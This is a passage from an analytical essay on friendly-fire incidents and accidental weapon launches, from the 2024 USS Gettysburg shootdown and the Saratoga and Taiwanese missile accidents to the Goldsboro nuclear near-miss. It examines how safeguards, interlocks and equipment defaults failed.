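| Later in the evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders reassign strike jets to defend the ships |
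| 11.25 to 11.26 pm | Gettysburg launches a missile at each of two returning jets |
| From 11.25 pm | A military lawyer on the strike group's staff sees friendly tracks where the display had shown an enemy missile; a voice on the radio then says, "Stop shooting at us" |
| Until almost 11.30 pm | The battle watch captain gives no order to stop |

The crew's usual means of recognising friendly aircraft were all unreliable that night. The identification, friend or foe (IFF) equipment had failed intermittently for weeks. Link 16, which should have shown the jets' positions, had also become noticeably worse. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the launches. A radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble with its radar.

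A new watch had just taken over in the combat information centre. The Washington Times (2025) reports that its members did not know about the IFF fault, so the jets appeared to them as unknown contacts. A missing IFF reply is evidence of an enemy only if the equipment that sends the query is working. The operators assumed that it was, and wrongly concluded that the jets were hostile.

They also believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. If that had been true, anything still flying towards the ships would have been neutral or hostile, and the Houthis had been firing missiles and drones for hours. Each false belief made the other harder to notice. An operator who knew that jets were still in the air might have asked why none of them showed up as friendly, and one who knew about the IFF fault might have been slower to trust the count of landed aircraft.

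The crew had little other information to check the count against. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that Gettysburg took no part in planning the strikes, and that members of the watch did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. The carrier's air wing had prepared an air defence briefing that did not reach all the units involved. Some radio messages about the returning jets went unacknowledged.

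The captain, Justin Hodges, decided to fire. Earlier that evening, Hodges had been surprised to learn that commanders were reassigning strike jets, and had called superiors to voice concern. Hodges therefore knew that the plan had changed and had reason to distrust any assumption about who had landed. The investigators concluded that the captain "had low situational awareness" and that the team in the combat information centre could not help restore it. The crew also tracked a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

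### An interlock that silence does not trigger

Gettysburg reportedly had a safeguard against this error. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, described it in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* months before the Navy released its findings. Before any launch, the ship automatically sends the target a coded IFF challenge that only friendly aircraft can answer. If the target answers correctly, the missile system will not fire.

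This interlock blocks a launch only when it receives evidence that the target is friendly. A friendly jet with a broken transponder sends no answer, just like an enemy missile, and an answer that gets stuck in the ship's computer has the same effect as no answer. When the IFF system fails, the interlock no longer protects friendly aircraft, but the ship can still fire.

Its designers had a good reason for this choice. If the system required proof that a target was hostile, a ship could not shoot at an incoming missile, which carries nothing to identify whose it is. Blocking all launches during an IFF fault would leave the crew defenceless during an attack. A less drastic option is to tell the person about to fire that the check has not worked. A message such as "No friendly reply: IFF faulty" would have contradicted one of the crew's false beliefs when it mattered, and would have taken almost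 no time.

Eyer describes further missed chances. One operator received a friendly reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted radar coverage. When the radar found the jet again, somebody labelled it a missile. Another operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the report got stuck in the computer. Eyer relied on people who knew about parts of the incident, and the public version of the investigation is too redacted to confirm all of this. The main points fit what the Navy later disclosed about the faulty IFF system and the poor communication.

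Asking Hodges to confirm the order would probably have changed nothing, because Hodges believed missiles were coming. A call to the carrier could have helped, because people there knew jets were still landing. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' finding that watch officers across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. Eyer adds that someone announced on the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough for anyone to act.

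The Navy could require a cruiser to get an answer from the carrier before firing at an unknown object on the carrier's landing approach. The difficulty is deciding what the cruiser should do if no answer comes. If it must wait, a real missile could get through while the radio circuit is busy. If it may fire after ten seconds of silence, missing a reply would lead it to shoot down a friendly aircraft, as the Gettysburg did in 2024. The rule would work best if the carrier continuously sent the number of aircraft still to land, so the cruiser's crew did not have to ask.

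### Blame, training and repairs

The investigators put most of the blame on Hodges, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent", but they also found that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, cites too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up, and persisting, when a colleague is about to make a mistake.

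The training record makes this criticism credible. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A planned ten-day exercise with the group had shrunk to two days because the Navy was short of refuelling ships on the US East Coast. One strike group official told investigators that there had been no chance to find out what didn't work and try something else. With so little practice together, a sailor on one ship might hesitate to contradict an officer on another.

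Investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s*. This resembles automation bias, but rather than simply accepting a computer's label, the crew treated the absence of a friendly signal as information when much of the equipment that should have supplied it was faulty.

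It is less clear how much Hodges could have known about the faults. The investigators held that he could have understood and reduced the risks from both the equipment and the crew's poor proficiency. Eyer argued that the shootdown was "inevitable" because the Navy had delivered Aegis software with serious faults and had not told the ship about them. Hodges could not have corrected hidden software faults, but the IFF and Link 16 failures had been visible for weeks, and he could have ordered extra checks without knowing their cause. The same article also reports that one operator had correctly identified the jet, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the shootdown was inevitable.

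Senior officers accepted part of the responsibility. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group. Most of what the Navy did to individuals is secret. U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) describes an ordinary handover on 30 January 2025, almost two years after Hodges took command, which The Washington Times calls a standard tour. Air Force Times and TWZ report that the Navy "relieved" Hodges that month, a word the Navy uses for both dismissals and ordinary handovers.

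The repairs have gone beyond one ship. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but affected the fleet, and that work on the software was continuing. According to TWZ, the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the shootdown and had started 15 training initiatives. It also created an Office of Warfighting Advantage to put lessons from such accidents into future training. A senior official admitted to not being fully confident that the Navy had dealt with everything that could go wrong.

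Better software should make the existing interlock more reliable, because more friendly replies will reach it. Crews still need training for cases in which no reply comes. The best evidence that the changes work would be test results showing how often crews now recognise friendly aircraft when IFF or Link 16 is not working, but the Navy has not published any.

### Stopping a missile in flight

An abort gives people one more chance after every earlier safeguard has failed. Its default is the opposite of a firing step's, because a missile in the air continues unless somebody intervenes. People must therefore notice the error, decide to abort and get the order to the right console before the missile arrives.

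The launch went as Hodges intended, so nothing about it revealed the error. The jet's crew could see the error when a missile they had thought was meant for a Houthi drone turned towards them, and the lawyer could see it from the friendly tracks. An abort after a deliberate launch therefore depends on someone other than the shooter noticing the error and reaching the shooter in time.

Subordinate commanders in the strike group act on their own judgment, but the admiral may overrule them at any moment, which the Navy calls command by negation. On the carrier, the battle watch captain acts for the admiral. The Navy also has a code word for suspected friendly fire, "Bittersweet". According to the investigators, the battle watch captain gave no order to cancel the engagement or stop firing for almost five minutes after the first report.

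The five-minute delay mattered less to the two jets than its length suggests. Both launches took place at 11.25 or 11.26 pm, and a missile covers a few miles in seconds, so both missiles had finished their flights long before the five minutes were up. An immediate order would probably have come too late for the first jet, because its loss was itself the main warning. It might have prevented the second launch or diverted the second missile, and the investigators concluded that the admiral should have stopped Gettysburg from firing again. For the rest of the five minutes, the people most at risk were the crews of the third jet and of any others still in the air.

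The wording of the order also matters. In US air defence terminology, "hold fire" has traditionally meant that crews must stop firing and, if possible, prevent missiles already in flight from reaching their targets, while "cease fire" has let those missiles continue. An officer who shouts "cease fire", the more familiar phrase, could therefore stop the next launch but not the missile already in the air.

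Accounts differ on whether anyone on Gettysburg aborted the second missile. *Stress of Houthi Combat Was a Key Factor* states that the ship "stopped the second missile shortly before impact", and The Washington Times reports that the missile "deactivated". The jet's crew did not describe an abort. They turned on their afterburners and considered ejecting, then saw the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, shook the jet and exploded in the water. A Super Hornet is about 60 feet long, so this distance is consistent with The Aviationist's figure of 100 feet.

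These accounts are compatible. A missile's motor can burn out well before the missile reaches its target, so what the crew saw neither proves nor rules out an abort. In the final part of their flight, most versions of the SM-2, the type Gettysburg fired, home in on radar energy that the ship bounces off the target. If an operator switched off that beam, the missile would lose its target and might pass close behind it. Shortly after the shootdown, The Maritime Executive reported that the Navy was investigating whether someone had shut off the guidance. The official summary a year later called the event a "near miss" and did not settle the question. An abort is plausible, but the pilot's manoeuvre, a technical failure or luck could also have saved the jet.

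If an operator did cut the beam, they did so without an order from the battle watch captain, which suggests that console operators should have the authority to abort, as well as the admiral's staff. The risk is that an operator could mistake an enemy missile for a jet and call off the shot that would have saved the carrier.

Designers could also make a missile's flight safer by default with a control like the hold-down switches on machinery. The ship's beam would stay on only while an operator kept confirming the target, so the missile would miss if the crew froze. But crews in combat are distracted more often than they are wrong about a target, so such a control would waste many shots at real incoming missiles. It also would not stop an operator who kept confirming the wrong target.

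A late abort can save the people in an aircraft without saving the aircraft. The first crew ejected before the missile struck. The second crew nearly ejected too, and if they had, the Navy would have lost a second jet even though the missile missed. The passengers on Flight 752 had no ejection seats, so an abort can protect people on an airliner only if it works before impact.

### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

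Friendly fire destroyed three more American jets early in the war between the United States and Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US Central Command announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three F-15E fighters just after 7 am Kuwaiti time on 2 March, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the error. The command said an investigation was under way.

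*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported in September that data from the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, also list all three F-15Es as friendly-fire losses. This confirms the type of incident but does not explain how it happened.

Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, cites press reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter may have launched three missiles while Iranian drones were entering the country's airspace, although the term "air defences" suggests missiles launched from the ground. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, describes the report of a single fighter as uncorroborated. In June, Iranian state television broadcast an interview with three masked men who said they had bombed a US base in Kuwait from two low-flying F-5 fighters, and that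 their raid had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting down the F-15s. Their claim deserves at least as much caution, because they had an obvious interest in taking credit.

If one pilot did fire three times, each shot took a deliberate step, and another prompt probably would not have helped. A controller who knew where the American jets were could have helped if the pilot was in contact with one. A warning after the first hit might also have saved the other two aircraft, depending on the time between shots. Neither CENTCOM nor the press reports give those intervals or mention an attempt to abort.

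The most recent case is still under full investigation, and the findings so far are preliminary. On 4 December 2026 the pilot of a US Air Force F-16 ejected near the coast of Oman, close to the Strait of Hormuz, and rescuers recovered the pilot in good condition. Two days later Central Command attributed the ejection to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Central Command also said the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats to shipping and US forces.

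"Incorrect targeting" could mean that the other pilot selected the F-16 believing it was an enemy, or selected the wrong object on a display while aiming at a drone. A confirmation prompt that named the selected target might catch the second error but probably not the first. It is also unclear whether anything hit the F-16 before it went down. If a missile missed it or somebody called one off, the pilot may have ejected from an undamaged aircraft, as the second crew over the Red Sea nearly did.

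## Weapons fired or aimed on a wrong setting, 1992 to 2025

The people who shot down Flight 752 and the Super Hornet over the Red Sea misidentified an aircraft, but in five other accidents between 1992 and 2025, people were wrong about their own equipment or the numbers stored in it. Sailors on an American carrier mistook a drill for a battle. A Taiwanese petty officer practised a launch without noticing that the console was in combat mode. An American air controller in Afghanistan apparently thought that a GPS receiver still held a target's coordinates. Four of the five accidents happened in peacetime, when no enemy was about to attack and keeping the weapons safe would have had almost no disadvantage.

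### "Arm and tune" on USS Saratoga

Shortly after midnight on 2 October 1992, the US aircraft carrier Saratoga fired two live Sea Sparrow missiles at the Turkish destroyer Muavenet, about three miles away. The missiles hit the bridge, killing five sailors, including the commanding officer, and seriously injuring 13 others. The two ships were on opposite sides in a NATO exercise that allowed only simulated attacks. The Naval Safety Command has published a minute-by-minute account based on the Navy's court of inquiry.

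Sea Sparrow is a short-range missile that defends a ship against other missiles and fast boats. Saratoga's crew deliberately took every step needed to fire it, which nobody could have done by bumping a button. A sailor had to go to the launcher, move its switches from "inhibit" to "arm" and turn its plugs from "safe" to "operate". An operator in the missile control room then had to press a "firing authorized" button, choose how many missiles to launch, assign a launcher and press the fire button.

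The officer in charge of the combat direction centre, where the crew tracks contacts and controls weapons, had planned a simulated missile attack that evening but did not make sure everyone taking part knew about it. Just after 11.30 pm, a supervisor woke the two sailors who ran the missile control room. One of them thought at first it was an exercise, but they had never had an unplanned missile drill in the middle of the night, and the officers sounded urgent. The target acquisition operator sat down at a console in the combat direction centre without a briefing and at first without a headset. The tactical action officer told the operator to "take" three ships, a term used in real engagements. Neither that officer nor the ship's weapons coordinator used the word "exercise".

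At 11.53 pm the target acquisition operator asked for permission to "arm and tune" the missiles. The weapons coordinator passed on the request, the tactical action officer granted it, and the operator relayed the order to the missile crew.

| Person | Knew it was a drill | Understanding of "arm and tune" | Whom they could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical action officer | Yes | Did not know that it meant live arming | The target acquisition operator, in the same room |
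| Weapons coordinator | Yes | Did not know that it meant live arming | The target acquisition operator, in the same room |
| Target acquisition operator | No | Arm the missiles for a real firing | Both officers |
| Two-person missile crew | No | Arm the missiles for a real firing | Only the target acquisition operator |

The officers should have ended the drill when they received the request, because it meant that the crew was about to arm real missiles. They had the authority to refuse and nearly ten minutes to change their minds, but they did not know what they were permitting. The sailors had learned in training that the command to arm came only before an actual firing, so the officers' permission seemed to confirm that the attack was real. Similarly, the person who gave the order to ready the Patriot launchers in 2003 apparently did not know what it would cause.

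One sailor in the missile control room asked, "Is this the real thing?" The target acquisition operator said that it was, without checking with the officers. The two missile crew members had no other line to the combat direction centre and could not tell whether the ships on their screens were friendly. One of them went to the launcher to change the switches and plugs, and heard jets preparing to take off, which made the attack seem even more real.

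At 12.03 am the tactical action officer gave the order "free and take", and the crew fired about a minute later. When the operator reported the launch, the reply was "What do you mean, birds away?!" The missiles struck 17 seconds after launch. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Missile Probe Points to Human Error* (1992), Sea Sparrow had a self-destruct feature to protect friendly ships, but the officers had only seconds to realize that the missiles were real and trigger the self-destruct.

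Since the crew meant to fire, an extra step would have helped only if it had been controlled by someone who knew the attack was simulated. An officer could have gone to the launcher before the drill, checked that the plugs were at "safe" and kept anyone from turning them. On Saratoga, the people who had to turn the plugs had not been told about the drill.

The court of inquiry cleared the sailor who pressed the fire button because the sailor had carried out what seemed to be a lawful order against a real enemy. It blamed poor briefing, a lack of standard terms and checklists, and the operator's failure to question the officers. It also found that the target acquisition console had been unstaffed earlier that night because the ship's instructions contradicted each other. An operator who had been on watch all evening would have known about the exercise. Saratoga's operations department had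 just won an award as the best on any carrier on the US east coast, so these failures can't all be put down to an unusually bad crew.

About 300 Turkish sailors sued the United States. The trial judge, Schlesinger (1996), wrote in *Aktepe v. United States* that both sides agreed the equipment had worked correctly and that no Navy rule required anyone to announce "THIS IS A DRILL". Schlesinger ruled for the government, and Black (1997) upheld the ruling on appeal. Black reasoned that to find the Navy negligent for not informing sailors, a court would have to judge how realistic combat training needs to be, and that the Constitution leaves such questions to the military and the elected branches.

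Black was right that realism has some value, because sailors who know that nothing can go wrong may practise less seriously, but a crew can believe it is under attack even when its missiles cannot fire. The Navy first responded by ordering ships to remove some of the parts that Sea Sparrow needs to fire, though commanders could keep the system working where a ship needed it for self-defence, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *NAVY RESTRICTS MISSILE SYSTEM* (1992). Removing a part protects people even if the people in the drill misunderstand one another. It also leaves the ship less able to defend itself, as the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Halts Missile Use in Wake of Turkish Deaths* observed at the time, so the order could not last.

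The court of inquiry recommended longer-term changes, including standard terms, a checklist for drills without firing, and equipment that would let officers overrule an engagement. The Navy has since standardised its terms and checklists and upgraded the hardware. The court also recommended that sailors repeat orders back. This catches misheard words, but everyone on Saratoga heard "arm and tune" correctly, so the officers would still have approved if the operator had repeated it. An answer in different words, such as "Arming live missiles now", would have been far more likely to alarm them.

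### A Taiwanese missile launched during practice

On 1 July 2016, a petty officer on a Taiwanese navy corvette in harbour at Zuoying fired a live Hsiung Feng III, a supersonic anti-ship missile, while practising a launch. It flew for about two minutes towards a simulated target near the Penghu Islands and hit a fishing boat, killing the captain and injuring the three others aboard.

The crew was preparing for an annual inspection. The fullest account comes from the Control Yuan, the branch of Taiwan's government that investigates officials. Its *彈劾案文*, the impeachment of nine officers and officials, describes the sequence of events in detail, and its *調查報告*, the investigation report, explains how the ship's bad habits had developed. The ship had several safeguards. One, which Saratoga lacked, was a separate connector that each missile needed to complete its firing circuit. The crew was supposed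 to keep these connectors locked away.

| Safeguard | How it should have worked | What happened on 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| Test sets | A device takes the place of a missile, so a launch command fires nothing | The crew installed two, but two live missiles remained in the other positions |
| Firing connectors | Crews attach them to live missiles only to fire, or for a supervised test | The crew attached them to both test sets and both live missiles |
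| Training mode | The console simulates a launch | The chief petty officer set the console to combat mode to test the circuits, and left it there |
| Supervision | A supervisor stays while live missiles have connectors | The chief left the operator alone for five to seven minutes |
| Two keys | The operator presses "launch" and then "confirm" | The operator pressed both as practice |

Any one of the first three safeguards would have kept the missile on the ship, and the connectors nearly did. When the console's display failed earlier that morning, the chief had a sailor remove all four connectors and leave them in the radar room. The operator later walked past, saw them and put them back on. Someone who finds loose parts before an inspection may assume a colleague forgot to fit them. If the connectors had been back in the safe, the operator would have had to ask for them.

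The chief then told the operator to enter two simulated targets and wait for the inspectors. Instead, the operator rehearsed the whole launch sequence. The console automatically picked two positions, one with a test set and one with a live missile. The command sent to the test set launched nothing, but the other command launched the live missile. The operator pressed "cancel", but the missile had already gone. The crew could not abort the flight because nobody had expected a launch. According to Liberty Times Net, the defence ministry said the navy fitted self-destruct devices only for formal exercises, and this was a test of training.

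This was a mode error, since the same key presses would have been harmless in training mode. The screen labelled the missile as live and ready to fire, but an operator who expects a simulation has little reason to read such warnings closely, especially after about four hours' sleep. A training mode that looks almost the same as combat mode prepares crews well for the real console, but makes this error easier to make.

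The Control Yuan found that the chief had selected combat mode earlier for a test and that the operator had pressed the keys deliberately. Earlier accounts were different. On the day of the launch, Defense News (2016) quoted an unnamed ministry official who said a sailor had switched the console from simulation to combat mode. In August the navy's chief of staff said the operator had "accidentally hit the launch button", as reported by Chen in *MND explains cause of missile incident*. If either of these accounts had been right, a lock on the mode switch or a cover on the button might have been enough to prevent another launch.

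The Control Yuan's version is the most convincing. Its investigators held 83 interview sessions and went aboard to examine the launch procedure. An accidental launch is also unlikely because the procedure requires pressing two keys. The defence ministry largely agreed in its report. According to the Central News Agency's *Poor discipline blamed for Navy's July missile accident* (2016), the ministry found that the chief had set the combat mode and that the operator had gone on to the launch procedure after entering the targets.

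Crews also needed combat mode to test the firing circuits with test sets in place, which helps explain why the chief selected it. The operator could not tell from the label "combat" whether the next key press would fire a missile, because that also depended on what was connected outside on the deck. A console that blocked launch commands in combat mode while both test sets and live missiles were connected would have caught this dangerous combination, which no ordinary drill or attack requires.

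The chief believed, with some reason, that inspectors wanted to see every missile connected. Since 2014, two of the 12 ships of this class had drawn four or five connectors for each inspection, although two connectors would have been enough, and inspectors had not objected. The navy's scoring sheet had once specified that crews should test the system with test sets and in training mode. A revision removed that wording, and later versions did not make clear whether the test should include live missiles. Crews who wanted a good mark could reasonably read the vaguer wording as a request to show that everything worked.

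A notice at the console still told crews not to attach connectors to missiles during tests unless they were going to fire. But according to the Control Yuan's *糾正案文*, a formal reprimand of the defence ministry, the navy had produced no drill manual for the missile on these ships in almost six years of service. Several officers told investigators that they did not understand the weapon well and left the details to petty officers. An officer in the room might therefore have helped less than the rule-makers assumed, though even one who knew nothing else about the missile could have asked why the screen showed a live missile.

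In 2017 a court convicted three navy men of causing death by negligence. The court sentenced the operator to 18 months in prison and the chief to two years, according to Liberty Times Net. *Officer receives reduced sentence in accidental missile launch appeal* (Focus Taiwan, 2018) reports that an appeal court reduced one of the three sentences. The chief's longer sentence fits the Control Yuan's findings, because he had created the conditions in which a practice run could kill someone.

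Less than four weeks after the launch, the navy added a drill procedure that forbids crews from using test sets and connectors separately. The rule is clearer than the old notice, but it still relies on tired people remembering it. Chen reported that the navy's chief of staff also promised to redesign the missile system. A practice connector that fits only a test set would be a useful change. Crews could keep the real connectors locked up through every drill and inspection, and a sailor who found a practice connector on a table could do no harm with it.

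### BrahMos: another set of connectors

Indian forces made a similar error on 9 March 2022, when they launched a BrahMos cruise missile that flew into Pakistan and came down near Mian Channu. It had no live warhead and hurt nobody. India first attributed the launch to a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, but an air force inquiry later blamed departures from standard procedure, and the government dismissed three officers.

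According to press reports, the air force later told the Delhi High Court that the inquiry had found the crew left the missiles' combat connectors attached to the launcher's junction box. Disconnecting them should have kept the missiles safe whatever happened at the controls. India's defence minister told parliament that the government was reviewing its procedures for operating, maintaining and inspecting such weapons, but the public record does not show exactly what changed.

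As in Taiwan, a connector protects people only while it is out, and crews have legitimate reasons to put it in. A crew can also leave it in without noticing, because a connected missile on its launcher looks and sounds the same as a disconnected one. A large flag that covers part of the control panel until the connectors are back in their rack would make the mistake visible. The accident was much more dangerous than the lack of casualties suggests, because both countries have nuclear weapons and Pakistan had to decide whether the missile was an attack while it was still in the air.

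### A GPS receiver that reset to its user's position

On 5 December 2001, during a battle north of Kandahar, Afghanistan, an American B-52 mistakenly dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on US and allied Afghan forces. The *Defense Department Report, December 5* lists three US Special Forces soldiers and five Afghan allies killed, and 19 Americans and an unspecified number of Afghans wounded. Hamid Karzai, who soon became Afghanistan's interim leader, was among the injured.

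The best-known explanation came from an unnamed senior defence official. According to Loeb's *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (2002), an Air Force controller on the ground was using a handheld GPS receiver to work out the coordinates of a Taliban position. Dawn's *Karzai lucky to be alive* (2002), which summarised the same report, adds that the battery died shortly after the controller entered the target. The controller replaced the battery but did not realise that the restarted receiver was showing its own position. Time's *The Curse of 'Friendly Fire'* also states that the B-52 received the controller's position as its aim point.

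This account rests on press reports and should carry less weight than the findings on Saratoga and the Taiwanese corvette. Keeter reported that Central Command and the Air Force had set up a team to review the bombing, but the Lawrence Journal-World wrote on 29 March 2002, five days after Loeb's article, that the case was still under review. The point of impact is uncertain, because officials first said that the bomb had exploded about 100 metres from American and allied forces, whereas Loeb wrote that it had landed on their command post. The Christian Science Monitor's *In era of high-tech warfare, 'friendly fire' risk grows* tells the battery story about a different bombing, near Mazar-e Sharif.

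The mechanism is still plausible. In this account, both the receiver and the bomb worked correctly. People mainly use a handheld GPS receiver to find out where they are, so showing its own position after a restart is a sensible default for a lost hiker or a soldier calling for rescue. The default becomes lethal when the user sends the displayed coordinates to a bomber as a target. Someone receiving coordinates by radio cannot tell from the numbers alone whether they mark a target or a friendly position.

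The numbers may not have looked wrong to the controller either. A target 2 kilometres to the north differs from the controller's position by only about 0.018 degrees of latitude. If the receiver had shown 31.868 before the restart and 31.850 afterwards (invented figures), the first three digits would have been the same. Someone under fire could easily miss the change, particularly without a written copy of the earlier reading.

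Other defaults would have had their own risks. The table compares three of them for a soldier who doesn't check the display.

| After a restart the receiver shows | The soldier reports their own position for rescue | The soldier sends the number as a target |
|---|---|---|
| Its own position | Rescuers go to the right place | The bomb falls on the soldier |
| The last coordinates entered | Rescuers may go to the enemy | The bomb goes to the intended target, unless it has moved |
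| Nothing until the user chooses | Rescue takes longer to arrange | The attack takes longer to arrange |

None of these defaults is safe for every use, because a default's safety depends on what people will do with the output, which the designers of a general-purpose device may not know. A blank display comes closest to being safe, because it prevents the user from sending a wrong number without noticing the restart. But entering the coordinates again takes a few seconds, which can matter to a team that the enemy is about to overrun.

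The console on the Taiwanese corvette had the opposite default to the GPS receiver, which reportedly caused harm by dropping what its user had entered. The Control Yuan found that the console kept its mode after a restart, so if a crew shut it down in combat mode, it would come back on in combat mode. This probably did not cause the launch on 1 July 2016, because the chief had chosen combat mode by hand after the repair, but it remained a risk for later crews.

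Starting that console in training mode would be safer in harbour. In battle, though, an operator could press "launch" against an approaching enemy ship and get only a simulated launch. A navy could reduce both risks by requiring operators to choose a mode after every restart and by giving the training screen a border of a different colour. The operator would lose a second or two, which would matter little because crews do not use this weapon against targets arriving within seconds.

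The GPS problem also has a simple remedy, a label that reads "your own position" beside the coordinates. Software that sends an aim point to an aircraft could also compare it with the sender's location. It should not block a match outright, because soldiers in desperate situations sometimes call for bombs very close to themselves. A message such as "This target is your own position" would alert a mistaken controller but leave the decision to them.

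Accurate weapons increase the need for such checks. The Christian Science Monitor notes that GPS and laser guidance make soldiers more confident about attacking close to their own troops. But if the coordinates are wrong, a more accurate bomb is more likely to hit the people there.

### Pocheon: correct coordinates in the second aircraft

On 6 March 2025, during a live-fire exercise, two South Korean KF-16 fighters bombed a village in Pocheon, near the border with North Korea, instead of the firing range their pilots had planned to hit. They dropped eight bombs, which injured dozens of civilians and soldiers but killed nobody.

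According to press reports of the air force's interim findings, the pilots had entered wrong coordinates for the lead aircraft while preparing the mission. They should have caught the error when they checked the entry, when they reviewed the data before takeoff, or when they looked for the target before releasing the bombs, but they missed it each time. Entering the wrong number was a slip, but by the time the jets reached Pocheon the pilots had a false belief about where the range was, and the release worked as they intended.

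The second aircraft had the correct coordinates, but its pilot was concentrating on keeping formation and dropped bombs along with the leader. Comparing the two aircraft's data could have exposed the error, but no one did so. Software that compared the coordinates before takeoff would have found the difference at once, without slowing the pilots' attack.

The air force suspended live-fire training and announced that pilots would have to confirm target coordinates with ground controllers before dropping live bombs. This check can catch a typing error only if the controller compares the pilot's coordinates with the original order instead of just repeating them back.

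## Nuclear weapons: safeguards built to need more than one step

The firing connectors in Taiwan and India depended on crews to follow procedure. Since the late 1950s, American nuclear weapons engineers have taken default-safe design further than engineers in any other field, trying to design weapons that stay safe even if the crew, the aircraft and the procedures all fail.

Insiders call the aim of nuclear weapon safeguards the "always/never rule". According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official handbook, a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorises it, and must never detonate otherwise. These requirements can conflict, as the historian Wellerstein noted in *The final switch* (2013), because every switch that could prevent an accidental explosion could also stick and prevent an authorised one.

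Early bombs largely avoided this conflict because crews kept the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that produces the nuclear explosion, outside the bomb until shortly before use. A crash might set off the bomb's ordinary explosives, but it could not cause a nuclear explosion. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) describes the drawbacks of this arrangement. It made the material hard to keep track of, exposed workers to more radiation, and could not work for missiles, because nobody can insert a part into a warhead in flight. From the late 1950s, manufacturers sealed the fissile material inside the weapon. This made the weapon ready at short notice, but its safety then depended on pins and switches.

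Officials were confident in these devices. In 1958 an officer assured President Eisenhower that the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation "approaches zero", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). Carl Carlson was more cautious. A young physicist who apparently drafted a 1959 study for Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' overall safety, he wrote that safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" as long as the military wanted weapons ready for immediate use.

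### Goldsboro, January 1961

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, after its right wing failed. It was on airborne alert, flying with nuclear weapons aboard and ready to attack. Two hydrogen bombs fell out, each with a yield of about 4 megatons, more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The first bomb went through almost the whole sequence of a real attack. Its safety pins were on lanyards that the crew could pull from the cockpit, and the aircraft pulled the pins out as it twisted apart. The bomb's generator then supplied power. Pressure switches responded to the fall, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, another switch sent the signal to fire. But the crew had never used their cockpit control to move the arm/safe switch from "safe", so the bomb did not detonate.

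The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never activated the high-voltage battery. The impact turned its arm/safe switch to "armed" but also damaged the contacts that the switch needed to work. The first bomb, by contrast, had power and a firing signal, but its switch was at "safe".

Parker Jones, who supervised Sandia's nuclear weapons safety department, reviewed the accident in 1969. The journalist Eric Schlosser later obtained his memo through a freedom of information request. Jones wrote that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had saved the country from a major catastrophe, as Vermont Public reported in *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013). The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) reports his explanation that one of the bomb's four safety mechanisms did not work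 in the air and the break-up of the aircraft defeated two others. Jones thought a short circuit in the last one could have meant "bad news – in spades".

In an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein quotes, a speaker describes the accident more calmly, remarking that some people could say the bomb "worked exactly like designed", while others could say that "all but one switch operated". Both descriptions fit the facts, but the first suggests more confidence in the last switch. According to the film, switches of this type had moved by accident in about 30 other incidents, which gives some reason to doubt them. Nobody can turn that count into a probability without knowing how many times crews flew or handled such bombs without trouble.

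The second bomb provides more direct evidence, since the crash turned its switch to "armed". But that bomb hit the ground in free fall, whereas the first came down by parachute with little damage, so the first bomb's switch was under less stress. Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, may have exaggerated in 1963 when he attributed the escape to "the failure of two wires to cross". Jones's judgement is easier to defend. The first bomb's switch worked as designed, but its designers had intended it to be one of several barriers.

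The sources also disagree about whether the second bomb's ordinary explosives went off. A 1987 Sandia history says they did, while Wolfgang and a published Defense Department summary say there was no explosion. Investigators found the bomb's switch intact enough to read its position, which fits better with there having been no explosion.

### Why a fall was not enough

At Goldsboro, a single cause defeated several safeguards. The pressure switches, the parachute and the timer looked like separate checks, but each in effect detected that the bomb had left an aircraft and was falling. When the aircraft broke up, they all responded as they would have in an attack. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, drew the lesson that because an accident can mimic normal flight, the weapon must also require a clear sign that a person intends to use it, which an accident is very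 unlikely to supply.

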